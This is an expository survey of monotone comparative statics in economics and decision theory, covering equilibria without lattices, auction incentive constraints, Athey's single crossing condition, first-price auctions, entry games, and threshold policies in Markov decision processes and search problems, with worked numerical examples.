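Lotteries over actions with several components need not form a lattice. Suppose an action is a pair of zeros and ones. One lottery gives (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability, and another does the same with (1,0) and (0,1). An even chance of (0,0) or (1,0) is below both lotteries, and so is an even chance of (0,0) or (0,1). Neither of these is above the other, and no other lottery above either one is below both original lotteries. So the original lotteries have no greatest lower bound, and Tarski's theorem doesn't apply.

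The March 2026 version of *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, by Che, Kim and Kojima, replaces the lattice with a weaker structure, a pseudo lattice. Any two elements must have at least one minimal upper bound, meaning one with no other upper bound below it, and at least one maximal lower bound, but they may have several of each. The two lotteries above satisfy this. A compact set with a smallest and a largest element is a complete pseudo lattice, and Che, Kim and Kojima prove that any nondecreasing map from such a set to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point. This structure is enough partly because the path from the bottom needs only limits of rising sequences, not meets of arbitrary sets.

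Best responses in mixed strategies cause a second difficulty. Even if a payoff is supermodular in a player's actions, the expected payoff may not satisfy the corresponding ordinal condition for lotteries. Che, Kim and Kojima get round this by looking only at the smallest and largest best responses:

1. A lottery's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from its possible actions. So a lottery is optimal only if it puts all its probability on optimal actions.
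2. If the payoff is supermodular, there is a smallest optimal action. Choosing it for certain is therefore the smallest best response, even among lotteries.
3. Increasing differences survive averaging over the opponents' lotteries. So this smallest best response never falls when those lotteries rise in stochastic dominance.

It follows that, even when players may randomise, the smallest and largest equilibria are pure and nondecreasing in t, and every mixed equilibrium lies between them. Milgrom and Roberts had already found the same bounds on mixed equilibria by eliminating dominated actions, but they assumed that payoffs are continuous in the opponents' actions, which the new proof does not require.

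Mixed equilibria between these bounds can fall as t rises. In one equilibrium of the three-action game at t = 0.5, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each is willing to randomise because the opponent's average action plus t equals 1. If t rises to 0.6, the average must fall to 0.4, so each player chooses 1 less often. Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, show that when differences are strictly increasing, equilibria in which at least two players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning processes, which is a reason not to expect such behaviour.

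The weaker structure is most useful for perfect equilibria, which Selten introduced in 1975 to exclude equilibria that depend on opponents never making mistakes. Suppose two players choose 0 or 1, and each receives 1 if both choose 1 and 0 otherwise. Both (0,0) and (1,1) are Nash equilibria, but if there is any chance that the opponent will choose 1 by mistake, choosing 1 is strictly better, so only (1,1) is perfect. The smallest Nash equilibrium may therefore not be perfect, so we can't infer how perfect equilibria move with t from the fact that it rises.

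Selten defined a perfect equilibrium of a finite game as a limit of equilibria of restricted games. In a restricted game, each player must choose every action with at least some small probability, and the limit is taken as these probabilities shrink to zero. Che, Kim and Kojima extend the definition to infinite games. The restricted sets of lotteries are complete pseudo lattices, though generally not lattices. The restricted game therefore has a smallest and a largest equilibrium, in which each player puts as much probability as possible on a single action. Both are nondecreasing in t if payoffs are supermodular and have increasing differences. By taking limits, Che, Kim and Kojima prove that a pure perfect equilibrium exists and that the set of perfect equilibria rises with t in the weak set order.

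They don't prove that there is a smallest or largest perfect equilibrium. The limit can depend on how the probabilities of the different mistakes shrink, and two such limits may be unordered. When either exists is still an open question.

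## Games with private information

Players often know something about themselves that others don't, such as what an object is worth to them or what it costs them to produce. Economists call this private information the player's type. We treat the type as a number t, which now serves as the parameter, and ask whether higher types choose higher actions.

### Two incentive constraints

Suppose a seller asks each buyer to report how much they value a good per unit. A buyer who reports t receives q(t) units and pays m(t). If the seller has a single object, q(t) is the probability of winning it and m(t) is the expected payment. A buyer whose true value is t gets tq(t) − m(t) by reporting honestly and tq(t') − m(t') by imitating type t'. If neither type gains by imitating the other, then

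tq(t) − m(t) ≥ tq(t') − m(t')

t'q(t') − m(t') ≥ t'q(t) − m(t).

Add the two inequalities, and the payments cancel, leaving

(t' − t)(q(t') − q(t)) ≥ 0.

So a buyer with a higher value never receives less. This step is part of the theory in *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981), which is about finding the auction that earns a seller the most when the seller doesn't know what buyers would pay. The proof is the same two-point argument as for the law of supply, with the buyer's value in place of the price and the payment in place of the cost. The possible reports form a menu that is the same for every type, and the gain from a larger q strictly rises with t, so no tie-breaking rule is needed.

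Suppose two types value an object at 4 and 10, and the seller wants to give the low type a winning probability of 0.8 and the high type only 0.3. The high type will accept the lower probability only if its expected payment falls by at least 5. But the low type would accept the lower probability for a reduction of just 2, so any discount large enough to make the high type report truthfully also leads the low type to claim the high value.

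Conversely, if q is nondecreasing, some payment rule makes honesty optimal. The seller can price each increase in q at the value of the lowest type that receives it. A buyer who imitates a higher type then pays more for the extra units than the buyer values them, and one who imitates a lower type gives up units priced at or below their value to the buyer. If the object goes to the buyer with the highest value, the winner then pays the second-highest value.

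The result also covers auctions in which nobody reports a value. In any equilibrium, a buyer could bid as another type would, so the same two constraints hold. *Preliminary notes on auction design* explains that this is why it is enough to study mechanisms in which buyers report honestly. The argument requires buyers' types to be independent. If they are correlated, a buyer who copies the bid of type t' has a different probability of winning from a buyer whose type is t', so the terms no longer cancel.

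### Athey's single crossing condition

In a game with private information, a strategy assigns an action to each of a player's possible types. In equilibrium, each type's action maximises its expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and what that type implies about the other players' types. Whether a player's best action rises with their type may therefore depend on whether the other players' actions rise with their own types.

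Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, dealt with this by restricting attention to nondecreasing strategies. The condition is that a player's expected payoff satisfies single crossing in the player's own action and type whenever all opponents use nondecreasing strategies. By the earlier results, the player's set of best actions then rises with type in the strong set order, so the player has a nondecreasing best response.

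This doesn't yet prove that an equilibrium exists. Tarski's theorem needn't apply, because players may not want to raise their actions when their opponents do. Athey instead uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which doesn't require best responses to be monotone in the opponents' strategies. For finitely many actions, the proof goes as follows:

1. A nondecreasing strategy is a step function, so one can describe it by its jump points, the types at which the player moves to a higher action. With actions 0, 1 and 2 and types between 0 and 1, the jump points (0.3, 0.7) mean that types below 0.3 choose 0, types between 0.3 and 0.7 choose 1, and higher types choose 2. The jump points (0.5, 0.5) mean that the player skips action 1.
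2. The types have a joint density, so the probability that a type falls exactly on a jump point is zero. What a player does there doesn't affect anyone else's expected payoff.
3. For the same reason, a small change in the opponents' jump points changes a player's expected payoff only slightly. A limit of best responses is therefore a best response to the limit of the opponents' strategies.
4. The possible lists of jump points form a compact, convex set. If each player's set of optimal lists is also convex, Kakutani's theorem gives a list for each player that is a best response to the others' lists.

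These lists describe an equilibrium in which every player's strategy is nondecreasing.

### Why ties matter for convexity

A set of lists is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If each type has a unique best action, only one list is optimal, so the set of optimal lists is automatically convex. But with finitely many actions, a range of types may be indifferent between two actions, and then several lists are optimal and convexity needs a proof.

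Suppose a player's best actions were:

| Type | Best actions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | {0,1} |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | {0,2} |
| Above 0.8 | {1,2} |

The smallest and largest best actions never fall as the type rises. One optimal strategy is to choose 1 below 0.2 and 2 above it, with jump points (0, 0.2). Another is to choose 0 below 0.8 and 1 above it, with jump points (0.8, 1). Their average, (0.4, 0.6), assigns action 1 to types between 0.4 and 0.6. Action 1 isn't optimal for those types, so the set of optimal lists of jump points isn't convex.

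Single crossing rules out this pattern. Since 1 is optimal for a low type and 0 is optimal for a middle type, the strong set order requires the larger choice, 1, to be optimal for the middle type too. The sets then become {0,1}, {0,1,2} and {1,2}, as in the table with ties in every row, and the averaged strategy is optimal. Athey proves that the strong set order always makes the set of optimal lists convex.

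Athey's proof needs the whole set of optimal strategies. Taking only the smallest best response would avoid working with sets, but that response can change abruptly when an opponent's jump points move slightly, and without continuity or monotonicity there may be no fixed point.

### From finitely many actions to an interval

If actions come from an interval, Athey solves the game on finer and finer grids, each time finding an equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies. Any sequence of bounded, nondecreasing functions has a subsequence that converges to a nondecreasing function. If payoffs are continuous in the actions, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. Monotonicity helps here too, because sequences of functions that oscillate more and more often need not have a convergent subsequence.

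Earlier existence proofs first established an equilibrium in mixed strategies, then replaced the randomisation with choices that depend on type. Athey notes that this requires each player's type to be independent of the others', at least once some common variable is known, and to affect only that player's own payoff. Her method allows correlated types and payoffs that depend on other players' types.

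### When the condition holds

If types are independent, a player's type doesn't change their beliefs about the opponents' types. The condition then holds if the player's payoff has increasing differences in their own action and type, because averaging over the opponents' types preserves increasing differences. This is true whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes.

When types are correlated, a player with a higher type may also expect different behaviour from opponents. Athey assumes that types are affiliated, meaning that their joint density is log-supermodular. With two players, a player with a higher type then considers higher types of the opponent relatively more likely. The condition holds if payoffs are supermodular in the actions and have increasing differences in a player's own action and everyone's types. A higher type then directly raises the gain from a higher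 action. It also leads the player to expect higher types, and hence higher actions, from the opponents, which raises the gain further.

Athey proves a similar result for log-supermodular payoffs, using the fact that averaging over affiliated types preserves log-supermodularity. The result covers many models in which firms with privately known costs set prices for competing products. A firm with unit cost t and price p earns (p − t) times its sales, and the condition holds if sales are log-supermodular in all the prices, so that a rise in rivals' prices makes the firm's demand less elastic.

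The condition fails in an example that Athey takes from Radner and Rosenthal (1982). Two players each choose one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the actions match. Types don't affect payoffs but are correlated, with a uniform distribution on the triangle where player 1's type is no higher than player 2's. If player 2 uses a nondecreasing strategy, player 1 wants to do the same, to match. But if player 1 uses a nondecreasing strategy, player 2 wants a nonincreasing one, to avoid matching. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

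### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Payoffs aren't continuous, because a bidder who slightly outbids a rival goes from losing to winning. Athey's theorem for finitely many actions still applies if bids must be in whole cents and single crossing holds.

In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, Reny and Zamir (2004) showed that single crossing can fail when there are at least three bidders who differ from one another, their signals are affiliated, and the object's value to one bidder depends on what the others know. They also showed that it fails only when both bids being compared lose money on average or when one of them ties for the winning bid with positive probability.

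Their examples of both have three bidders whose signals lie between 0 and 1. A signal is high if it is above 1/2 and low otherwise. Bidder 2's signal is independent of the others and equally likely to be high or low. Bidder 3's signal is high with probability 1/2 if bidder 1's is low, and 2/3 if bidder 1's is high.

In the example with losing bids, the object is worth 9 to bidder 1 if both rivals have high signals, 8 if only bidder 2 does, 2 if only bidder 3 does, and 1 if neither does. Each rival's bid rises with their signal, reaching 5 at a signal of 1/2 and 6 at a signal of 1. A bid of 6 therefore always wins, while a bid of 5 wins only if both rivals have low signals.

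In the example with ties, the object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2 has a high signal and nothing otherwise. Each rival bids 120 with a high signal and 0 with a low one, and a random draw decides ties. Bidder 1's expected payoffs are:

| Example | Bid | Payoff with a low signal | Payoff with a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing bids | 5 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Losing bids | 6 | −1 | −5/6 |
| Ties | 120 | 0 | 2 |
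| Ties | 167 | 1 | 1 |

With losing bids, a bid of 6 is as good as a bid of 5 when bidder 1's signal is low but worse when it is high. The high signal makes bidder 3 more likely to have a high signal too. This raises the average value of the object, which helps a bid of 6, but it helps a bid of 5 more by reducing the chance of winning an object worth only 1.

In the example with ties, bidder 1's signal gives no information about the object's value, so a bid of 167 earns 1 on average whatever the signal. A bid of 120 earns more when the signal is high, because bidder 3 is then more likely to bid 120 too. Bidder 3's bid reduces bidder 1's chance of winning from 1 to 1/2 when the object is worthless, but only from 1/2 to 1/3 when it is valuable. So the best of the bids 0, 120 and 167 falls from 167 to 120 as the signal rises.

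### A weaker condition for auctions

Reny and Zamir replace single crossing with a condition that leaves out both cases. It applies to any two bids that each have zero probability of tying for the winning bid. If the higher bid earns at least zero and at least as much as the lower one, it must remain at least as good as the lower one when the bidder's signal rises. If the lower bid earns at least zero and at least as much as the higher one, it must remain at least as good as the higher one when the signal falls.

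Losses matter because they affect how bidder 1's payoff from the higher bid, minus the payoff from the lower one, changes with the signals. If both bids would win, this difference is minus the extra payment. If only the higher bid would win, it is the whole payoff from winning with that bid. Higher signals among the rivals move bidder 1 from the first case to the second. If the lower bid is profitable when it wins, this move raises the difference on average, and affiliation ensures that a higher signal for bidder 1 does too. If the lower bid loses money, the difference can fall. In the example with loss-making bids, it is −1 when both rivals have low signals but −4 when only bidder 3 has a high one.

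The weaker condition is enough for an existence proof. A bidder can always stay out and earn zero, so a best response never loses money on average. To avoid ties, Reny and Zamir give each bidder a finite list of permitted bids, with no serious bid on two lists. Athey's argument then gives an equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies. As the lists become finer, a subsequence of these equilibria converges, and Reny and Zamir prove that ties for the winning bid have probability zero in the limit. The limit is therefore an equilibrium of the auction with unrestricted bids.

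The result doesn't extend to second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In Reny and Zamir's counterexample, bidder 1 has a signal of 1 or 2, bidder 2 has a signal of 0 or 4, and bidder 1 values the object at the sum of the two signals. Bidders 2 and 3 know their own values and bid them. Bidder 3's value is 0 when bidder 1's signal is 1, and 3 when bidder 1's signal is 2.

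With a signal of 1, bidder 1 values the object at 1 or 5 and the highest rival bid is 0 or 4, so winning earns a profit of 1 in either case. The best response is to bid above 4. With a signal of 2, winning brings a loss of 1 if bidder 2's signal is 0 and a profit of 2 if it is 4. If bidder 2's signal is 0 with probability above 2/3, bidder 1 does better to bid below 3 and lose. When bidder 1's signal is higher, the object is worth 1 more, but there is also another competitor, who raises the price by 3 when bidder 2's signal is 0.

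When signals have several components, a higher signal can lead to a lower bid even in a first-price auction. In another of their examples, bidder 1 values the object at 6 and also observes a public signal about the rivals' market. When the public signal is low, the rivals bid at most 3, so bidder 1 bids 3 and always wins. When it is high, the rivals bid 7 half the time and at most 1 otherwise. Beating a bid of 7 would mean paying more than the object is worth to bidder 1, who therefore bids only 1.

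### An entry game

Suppose two shops are each deciding whether to open on the same street. Each shop's type θ is uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, and only the shop itself knows it. Staying out pays 0. Entering pays

θ + 0.5·P(other enters) − c,

where c is the cost of entering. The shops are complements because each attracts customers who may visit the other.

The gain from entering strictly rises with θ, whatever the other shop does. Every best response is therefore to enter above some cutoff and stay out below it, and this cutoff is the strategy's only jump point. If the other shop's cutoff is k, it enters with probability 1 − k. The best cutoff is the type that gains exactly zero from entering, which is

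c − 0.5(1 − k).

In equilibrium both shops use the same cutoff, so k = c − 0.5(1 − k), which gives k = 2c − 1. This holds for c between 0.5 and 1, and the equilibrium is unique. When c rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the cutoff rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

If c rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other shop keeps its cutoff at 0.6, a shop's best cutoff rises only to 0.7. But the other shop also raises its cutoff, which makes entering less attractive. If the shops keep responding to each other, their cutoffs go from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on towards 0.8. Each increase is half the previous one, so the total increase is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2, twice the initial increase. The probability that a given shop enters falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

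If the shops instead compete for the same customers, the feedback between them reduces the effect of a higher cost on the cutoff. Suppose entering pays θ − 0.5·P(other enters) − c. Each shop still uses a cutoff, because a higher θ makes entering more attractive. The equilibrium cutoff rises from 0.6 at c = 0.4 to 0.8 at c = 0.7. A shop's best cutoff would rise to 0.9 if the other shop kept its cutoff at 0.6, but the other shop also becomes less likely to enter, which offsets part of the higher cost.

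Strong complementarity can produce several equilibria, and the middle one can move in the opposite direction to the shops' best responses, as in the earlier games. If the 0.5 in the original game becomes 1.2 and c is 1.1, there are three equilibria, in which the shops both always enter, both never enter, or both use a cutoff of 0.5. Raising c to 1.15 lowers the middle cutoff to 0.25. In all three equilibria, each shop's strategy is still nondecreasing in its own type, because this follows from the shop's own choice between entering and staying out.

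### Players who don't know the distribution of types

In the entry game, both shops know how types are distributed. *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* (van Sloun, 2025) instead lets each player hold any belief from a given set, and doesn't require players to predict each other's strategies correctly. A player's action only has to be optimal under some belief about the opponents, whose actions in that belief must also be optimal under some belief of their own, and so on.

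Van Sloun assumes that each player's expected payoff has increasing differences in their action and the pair formed by their type and beliefs. A higher belief is one that makes higher actions by opponents more likely. The set of beliefs about types must have a highest and a lowest member, and optimal actions must be unique and satisfy a continuity condition. Under these assumptions, the actions open to each type form an interval whose ends are both nondecreasing in the type.

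The proof combines the two-point argument with the repeated elimination used earlier for strategic complements. In each round, the lowest remaining action is the best response to the opponents' lowest remaining actions and the lowest belief about types, and the highest remaining action is the best response to the highest of each. New information therefore doesn't change the interval if the highest and lowest beliefs stay the same.

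In one of van Sloun's examples, two firms set prices for competing products. Suppose a firm that charges p sells 10 − p + p' units when its rival charges p', and each firm's unit cost is between 0 and 8. A firm may assign any probability to its rival's cost being in the upper half of this range, but it considers all costs within each half equally likely. A firm with unit cost θ can then justify any price from 11 + θ/2 to 13 + θ/2. It charges the lowest price if it expects a low-cost rival that also expects a low-cost rival, and so on, and the highest if it expects a high-cost rival that reasons in the corresponding way. If each firm could hold only one belief, a single price would remain for each cost.

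The same elimination works for the entry game with c = 0.8, where both shops know the distribution. If one shop's cutoff is between 0 and 1, the other's best cutoff is between 0.3 and 0.8. The next two rounds narrow this range to 0.45–0.7 and then 0.525–0.65, and continuing the elimination leaves only 0.6.

### When the equilibrium is unique

Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which the smallest and largest equilibria coincide. They assume that a player's marginal payoff falls at a rate of at least σ as the player's own action rises, and changes at a rate of at most τ as an opponent's action changes. A one-unit change in an opponent's action then moves the player's best response by at most τ/σ.

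With two players, a change in one player's action affects the other's, which then affects the first player's again. The product of the two ratios bounds the size of this feedback. If the product is below 1, the feedback dies out and there is only one equilibrium. This can hold even when one player responds more than one for one, as in an example with substitute actions where the ratios are 2 and 0.4 and their product is 0.8. With more players, the matrix of ratios must have a spectral radius below 1, so that repeated rounds of feedback shrink to zero.

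For games with complements, Su and Xu combine this with the iteration from the highest and lowest strategies. Under further smoothness conditions on payoffs and beliefs, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and in both, a small change in a player's type changes that player's action at most in proportion. If expected payoffs also satisfy a weak form of single crossing in action and type whenever opponents use nondecreasing strategies, both equilibria are nondecreasing in type. If the feedback also dies out, the two equilibria are the same.

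They also bound how far the equilibrium moves when the distribution of types changes. Let d be the largest direct response, with opponents' strategies held fixed, and let D be the distance between the old and new equilibria. If feedback multiplies any change by at most α < 1, then D ≤ d + αD, and so

D ≤ d/(1 − α).

The entry game has only two actions, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same inequality holds for its cutoffs. In this game, α is 0.5 and the direct response to the higher cost is 0.1, so the equilibrium cutoff can move by at most 0.2, and it moves by exactly that amount.

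## Why optimal policies are often thresholds

Each shop in the entry game opens when its type is above a cutoff. Many other optimal decisions have the same form, such as replacing a machine once it is worn enough or accepting an offer once it is high enough.

Let the parameter be a state s, such as a machine's wear, and let the decision maker choose between actions 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy assigns one of that state's maximisers. If an optimal policy is nondecreasing in s, it can't go back to 0 after reaching 1, so it is a threshold rule. With 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies but only 101 threshold rules, counting "always 0" and "always 1". Krishnamurthy (2015) points out in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that searching for the state where the action switches can be much easier than finding the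 best action separately for every state. With m actions, a nondecreasing policy changes at most m − 1 times.

### Which action to take at the cutoff

The course notes *Monotonicity of value function and optimal policies* (2023) use the example of a machine that costs 2s to operate for a period when its wear is s, and 20 to replace. Suppose that wear rises by 1 each period, up to a maximum of 10, and that a replaced machine starts the next period with a wear of 1. In the last period, operating is never more expensive than replacing. With two periods left, the total costs are:

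| Wear | Operate now | Replace now | Best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 22 | Operate |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | Either |
| 6 | 26 | 22 | Replace |

Let operating be action 0 and replacing be action 1. Always taking the smallest optimal action means replacing once wear reaches 6, and always taking the largest means replacing once it reaches 5. Both are threshold rules with the same cost. If several neighbouring states were tied, the cutoff could lie anywhere among them.

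When s is a real number and the gain from action 1 is continuous and strictly increasing, the gain is zero at a single cutoff s*. The smallest maximiser is then action 1 when s > s*, and the largest is action 1 when s ≥ s*. If the gain instead jumps from negative to positive at s*, the two actions may not tie there, and the payoffs at s* determine which is optimal.

### The Bellman equation

A decision today often affects tomorrow's state. Let V_n(s) be the highest expected total reward with n periods left, starting from state s. The Bellman equation expresses it in terms of the value with one period fewer:

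V_n(s) = max over a of Q_n(s,a), where Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_j P(j|s,a) V_{n−1}(j).

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, β is the discount factor, and P(j|s,a) is the probability that the next state is j. If the action value Q_n has increasing differences in s and a, the smallest and largest optimal actions are nondecreasing in s.

But Q_n contains V_{n−1}, which one doesn't know without solving the problem. The standard conditions therefore involve only rewards and transition probabilities. Let the states be 0, 1, …, N, and let T_k(s,a) be the probability that the next state is at least k. The conditions are:

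1. For each action, r(s,a) is nondecreasing in s.
2. For each action and each k, T_k(s,a) is nondecreasing in s, so a higher state today makes higher states tomorrow more likely.
3. r has increasing differences in s and a.
4. For each k, T_k has increasing differences in s and a, so the higher action does more to raise tomorrow's state (or less to lower it) when today's state is higher.

If the problem ends after finitely many periods, any final reward must also be nondecreasing in the state. Krishnamurthy credits these textbook conditions to Puterman and to Heyman and Sobel. Serfozo extended the second condition, known as stochastic monotonicity, to continuous states in 1976, according to the course notes.

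### The induction

The proof rewrites the expected future value. Reaching state j is worth V(0) plus every increase in V on the way up to j, so

Σ_j P(j|s,a) V(j) = V(0) + Σ_k [V(k) − V(k−1)] · T_k(s,a),

where k runs from 1 to N. If V is nondecreasing, every weight in square brackets is at least zero. Now suppose that V_{n−1} is nondecreasing.

1. By condition 2, each T_k is nondecreasing in s, so the expected future value is too. Adding the immediate reward, which is nondecreasing by condition 1, shows that Q_n(s,a) is nondecreasing in s for each action. The maximum of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing, so V_n is nondecreasing.
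2. By condition 4, each T_k has increasing differences, and a sum with nonnegative weights preserves them. Adding r, which has them by condition 3, shows that Q_n has increasing differences.

The first step lets the induction continue to n + 1, and the second shows that the policy is monotone with n periods left. If the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are bounded, V_n converges as n grows. Weak inequalities still hold in the limit, so the result also holds when the problem never ends.

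The machine example has costs instead of rewards, and a higher state is worse. The conditions are then that costs and future wear tend to rise with current wear s, and that the higher action's extra cost and its effect on each T_k fall as s rises. Replacing costs 20 − 2s more than operating, and this difference falls as s rises. Replacement also lowers future wear by more when s is higher, because an old machine's future wear tends to rise with s and a new machine's doesn't depend on it.

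The result reduces computation. If an algorithm goes through the states in increasing order and always selects the largest optimal action, it only has to search actions at or above the one selected in the previous state.

### Where the induction breaks

Suppose a worker with skill 0, 1 or 2 chooses between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job pays 0 and leaves skill unchanged. The hard job pays −4 at skills 0 and 1 and pays 1 at skill 2, and it always leaves the worker with skill 2. One period later, skills of 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 3 and 5, without discounting.

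| Skill | Total from the easy job | Total from the hard job | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Hard |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Easy |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Hard |

The first three conditions hold, but the optimal policy isn't a threshold rule in either direction. The fourth condition fails because the hard job raises skill only if the worker doesn't already have it. As skill rises, the hard job's effect on future value falls from 5 to 2 to 0, while its immediate advantage over the easy job is −4, −4 and then 1.

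The second step also fails if V falls anywhere. Some weights are then negative, and a negative weight turns increasing differences into decreasing ones.

Sometimes the second condition fails only because of how the states are ordered. In *MDP- Monotone Optimal Policies*, Bricker considers equipment that may break down, with age as the state. The owner immediately replaces a broken machine with a new one of age 0. If older machines fail more often, they are more likely to move to age 0, the lowest state, so the condition fails. Bricker instead treats "broken" as the highest state, where replacement is compulsory. An older machine is then more likely to move to a high state, as the condition requires.

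Reordering the states doesn't help when an action moves the state by one step. In Krishnamurthy's example, a transmitter has i packets in its buffer and a fixed number of time slots in which to send them. An attempt uses energy and removes one packet if it succeeds. Any packets left at the end incur a penalty. An attempt changes the probability of having at least k packets left only when i = k. As i rises, the effect on that probability is therefore zero, then negative, then zero again, which violates the fourth condition.

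The optimal policy is still a threshold in i if each additional unsent packet adds at least as much to the final penalty as the one before. The proof shows that the value function has the same property at every stage. Removing a packet is then worth at least as much when the buffer is fuller, so if an attempt is worthwhile with i packets, it is also worthwhile with i + 1. Each packet also adds more to expected cost when less time remains, so the threshold can only fall as the deadline approaches.

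Serfozo's *Optimal Control of Random Walks* studies a similar problem with rewards, where a controller influences whether a walk on the whole numbers steps forward or back. In one case, the controller should make backward steps more likely as the walk moves further out. If V is concave, a step back gains more, or loses less, at higher locations. But the maximum of concave functions need not be concave, so maximising over actions could destroy concavity during the induction. Serfozo's proof uses a separate result about when the maximum is concave.

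Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, keeps the first two conditions and weakens the last two. Take two actions and two states, s and a higher s'. For some positive number α, the higher action's immediate gain at s' must be at least α times its gain at s, and the same must hold, with the same α, for its effect on every T_k. The standard conditions are the case α = 1. For example, if the higher action's immediate loss shrinks from 1 at s to 0.25 at s' and its future benefit shrinks from 2 to 1, then α = 1/2 works for both, and the total gain stays positive.

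The same α must apply to rewards and transitions because, as before, the sum of two gains that each satisfy single crossing may violate it. With more than two actions, the condition compares neighbouring actions, and α must not decrease as the actions increase, as in the earlier test for interval dominance.

One can also prove that a threshold is optimal without showing that Q has increasing differences. In *Optimal Batching with Abandonment* (Wang and Pang, 2026), items arrive one at a time and may leave while they wait, and a firm decides when to process the batch. A larger batch raises both the reward from processing and the cost of waiting, so the first condition fails whichever way one orders the states. Wang and Pang instead calculate the value of each threshold rule directly, using the fact that the batch can grow by at most one item per period. They show that this value has a single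 peak as the threshold varies, and prove that no other policy does better than the threshold at that peak.

### Searching for a good offer

The argument is simplest when the value of one action doesn't depend on the state. Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, study a system that runs unobserved until a controller restarts it. They assume that the expected running cost never falls as time passes. The future cost after a restart doesn't depend on how long the system has been running, while the future cost of waiting never falls with that time. So once restarting is optimal, it stays optimal. They define the cutoff as the first time at which restarting is optimal, so the controller restarts if the two actions tie.

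The same reasoning applies to a person who receives one offer per period, drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. Accepting an offer ends the search, and the person can't return to a rejected offer. Waiting a period multiplies the value of what follows by a factor β between 0 and 1.

Let r be the value of rejecting the current offer and continuing optimally. Since offers are independent, r doesn't depend on the current offer x. The gain from accepting, x − r, strictly rises with x, so the best policy is to accept offers above r and reject those below it. At x = r the person is indifferent, but the probability of receiving exactly that offer is zero.

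To find r, note that the next offer is worth the larger of X and r, where X is its random size. It falls below r with probability r, in which case the person rejects it and has r. Otherwise they accept an offer that averages (1 + r)/2. The expected value is therefore

r · r + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = (1 + r²)/2.

The person has to wait one period for it, so

r = β(1 + r²)/2.

The solution between 0 and 1 is r = (1 − √(1 − β²))/β. For β = 0.8 the cutoff is 0.5, and for β = 0.96 it is 0.75. The person accepts each offer with probability 1 − r, so on average they look at two offers when β = 0.8 and four when β = 0.96. The equation's other solution, which is 2 when β = 0.8, is higher than any offer.

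If there is a last offer, the person accepts it whatever it is, so the cutoff for that offer is 0. With β = 0.8, working backwards gives a cutoff of 0.4 with one more offer to come, 0.464 with two and about 0.486 with three. The cutoff approaches 0.5 as the number of remaining offers grows.

The optimal policy may not be a threshold if the current offer contains information about later ones. Suppose offers can be 1, 2 or 6. An offer of 1 is always followed by another 1, and an offer of 2 or 6 is always followed by a 6. With β = 0.8, the person should accept 1, because waiting is worth only 0.8. They should reject 2, because waiting is worth 4.8, and accept 6. Raising the offer from 1 to 2 increases the value of accepting by 1 but increases the value of waiting by 4.

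### Ross's conjecture

Suppose a target is at one of two sites. Each search of site i costs C_i and misses a target there with probability α_i. After a failed search, a target at site 1 stays there with probability a, and a target at site 2 stays there with probability b. Otherwise, it moves to the other site. The searcher wants to find the target at the lowest expected cost. The state is the searcher's belief p, the probability that the target is at site 1.

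Ross conjectured in a 1983 textbook that some optimal policy is a threshold policy, where the searcher looks at site 2 when p is below a cutoff and at site 1 when p is above it. MacPhee and Jordan proved this in 1995 for a + b ≤ 1 and for some cases with a + b > 1. *A proof of Ross's conjecture for two-site moving-target search* (Li, August 2026) proved the remaining cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find and develop the proof.

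Let q_i(p) be the probability that a search of site i fails, and F_i(p) the searcher's belief after the failure and the target's move. The Bellman equation is

V(p) = min{C₁ + q₁(p)V(F₁(p)), C₂ + q₂(p)V(F₂(p))}.

Let D(p) be the first expression minus the second. Site 1 is strictly better when D(p) is negative, and site 2 when it is positive.

If a + b = 1, the target's next location doesn't depend on its current one, so the next belief equals a regardless of which site the searcher chose. Then D(p) = C₁ − C₂ + [q₁(p) − q₂(p)]V(a). As p rises, a search of site 1 becomes less likely to fail and a search of site 2 more likely to fail, so D falls and the optimal policy has a threshold.

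### Why the standard conditions fail

In the other cases, the next belief depends on which search failed, and the standard induction has two problems. First, V need not be monotone. Suppose that each search costs 1 and overlooks the target half the time, and that the searcher stops after at most two searches. The expected cost is 1.5 if the searcher knows the target is at site 1 or knows it is at site 2, but 1.75 if p = 1/2. The cost rises and then falls as p increases because a searcher who is unsure where the target is may search the wrong site.

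The second problem is that the choice of site affects the next belief most when the searcher is uncertain. Let a = b = 0.9. From p = 1/2, the next belief is about 0.37 after a failed search of site 1 and 0.63 after a failed search of site 2. After a failed search of either site, it is 0.1 from p = 0 and 0.9 from p = 1. The effect of the choice therefore grows and then shrinks as p rises, so the next belief has neither increasing nor decreasing differences. Proving directly that D never rises would require knowing how V changes with p, and V is the unknown in the equation.

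### The one-sided crossing property

Li proves a weaker property. Let D_n be the same difference in cost when the searcher may make at most n searches. For every p and every higher p',

if D_n(p) < 0, then D_n(p') ≤ 0.

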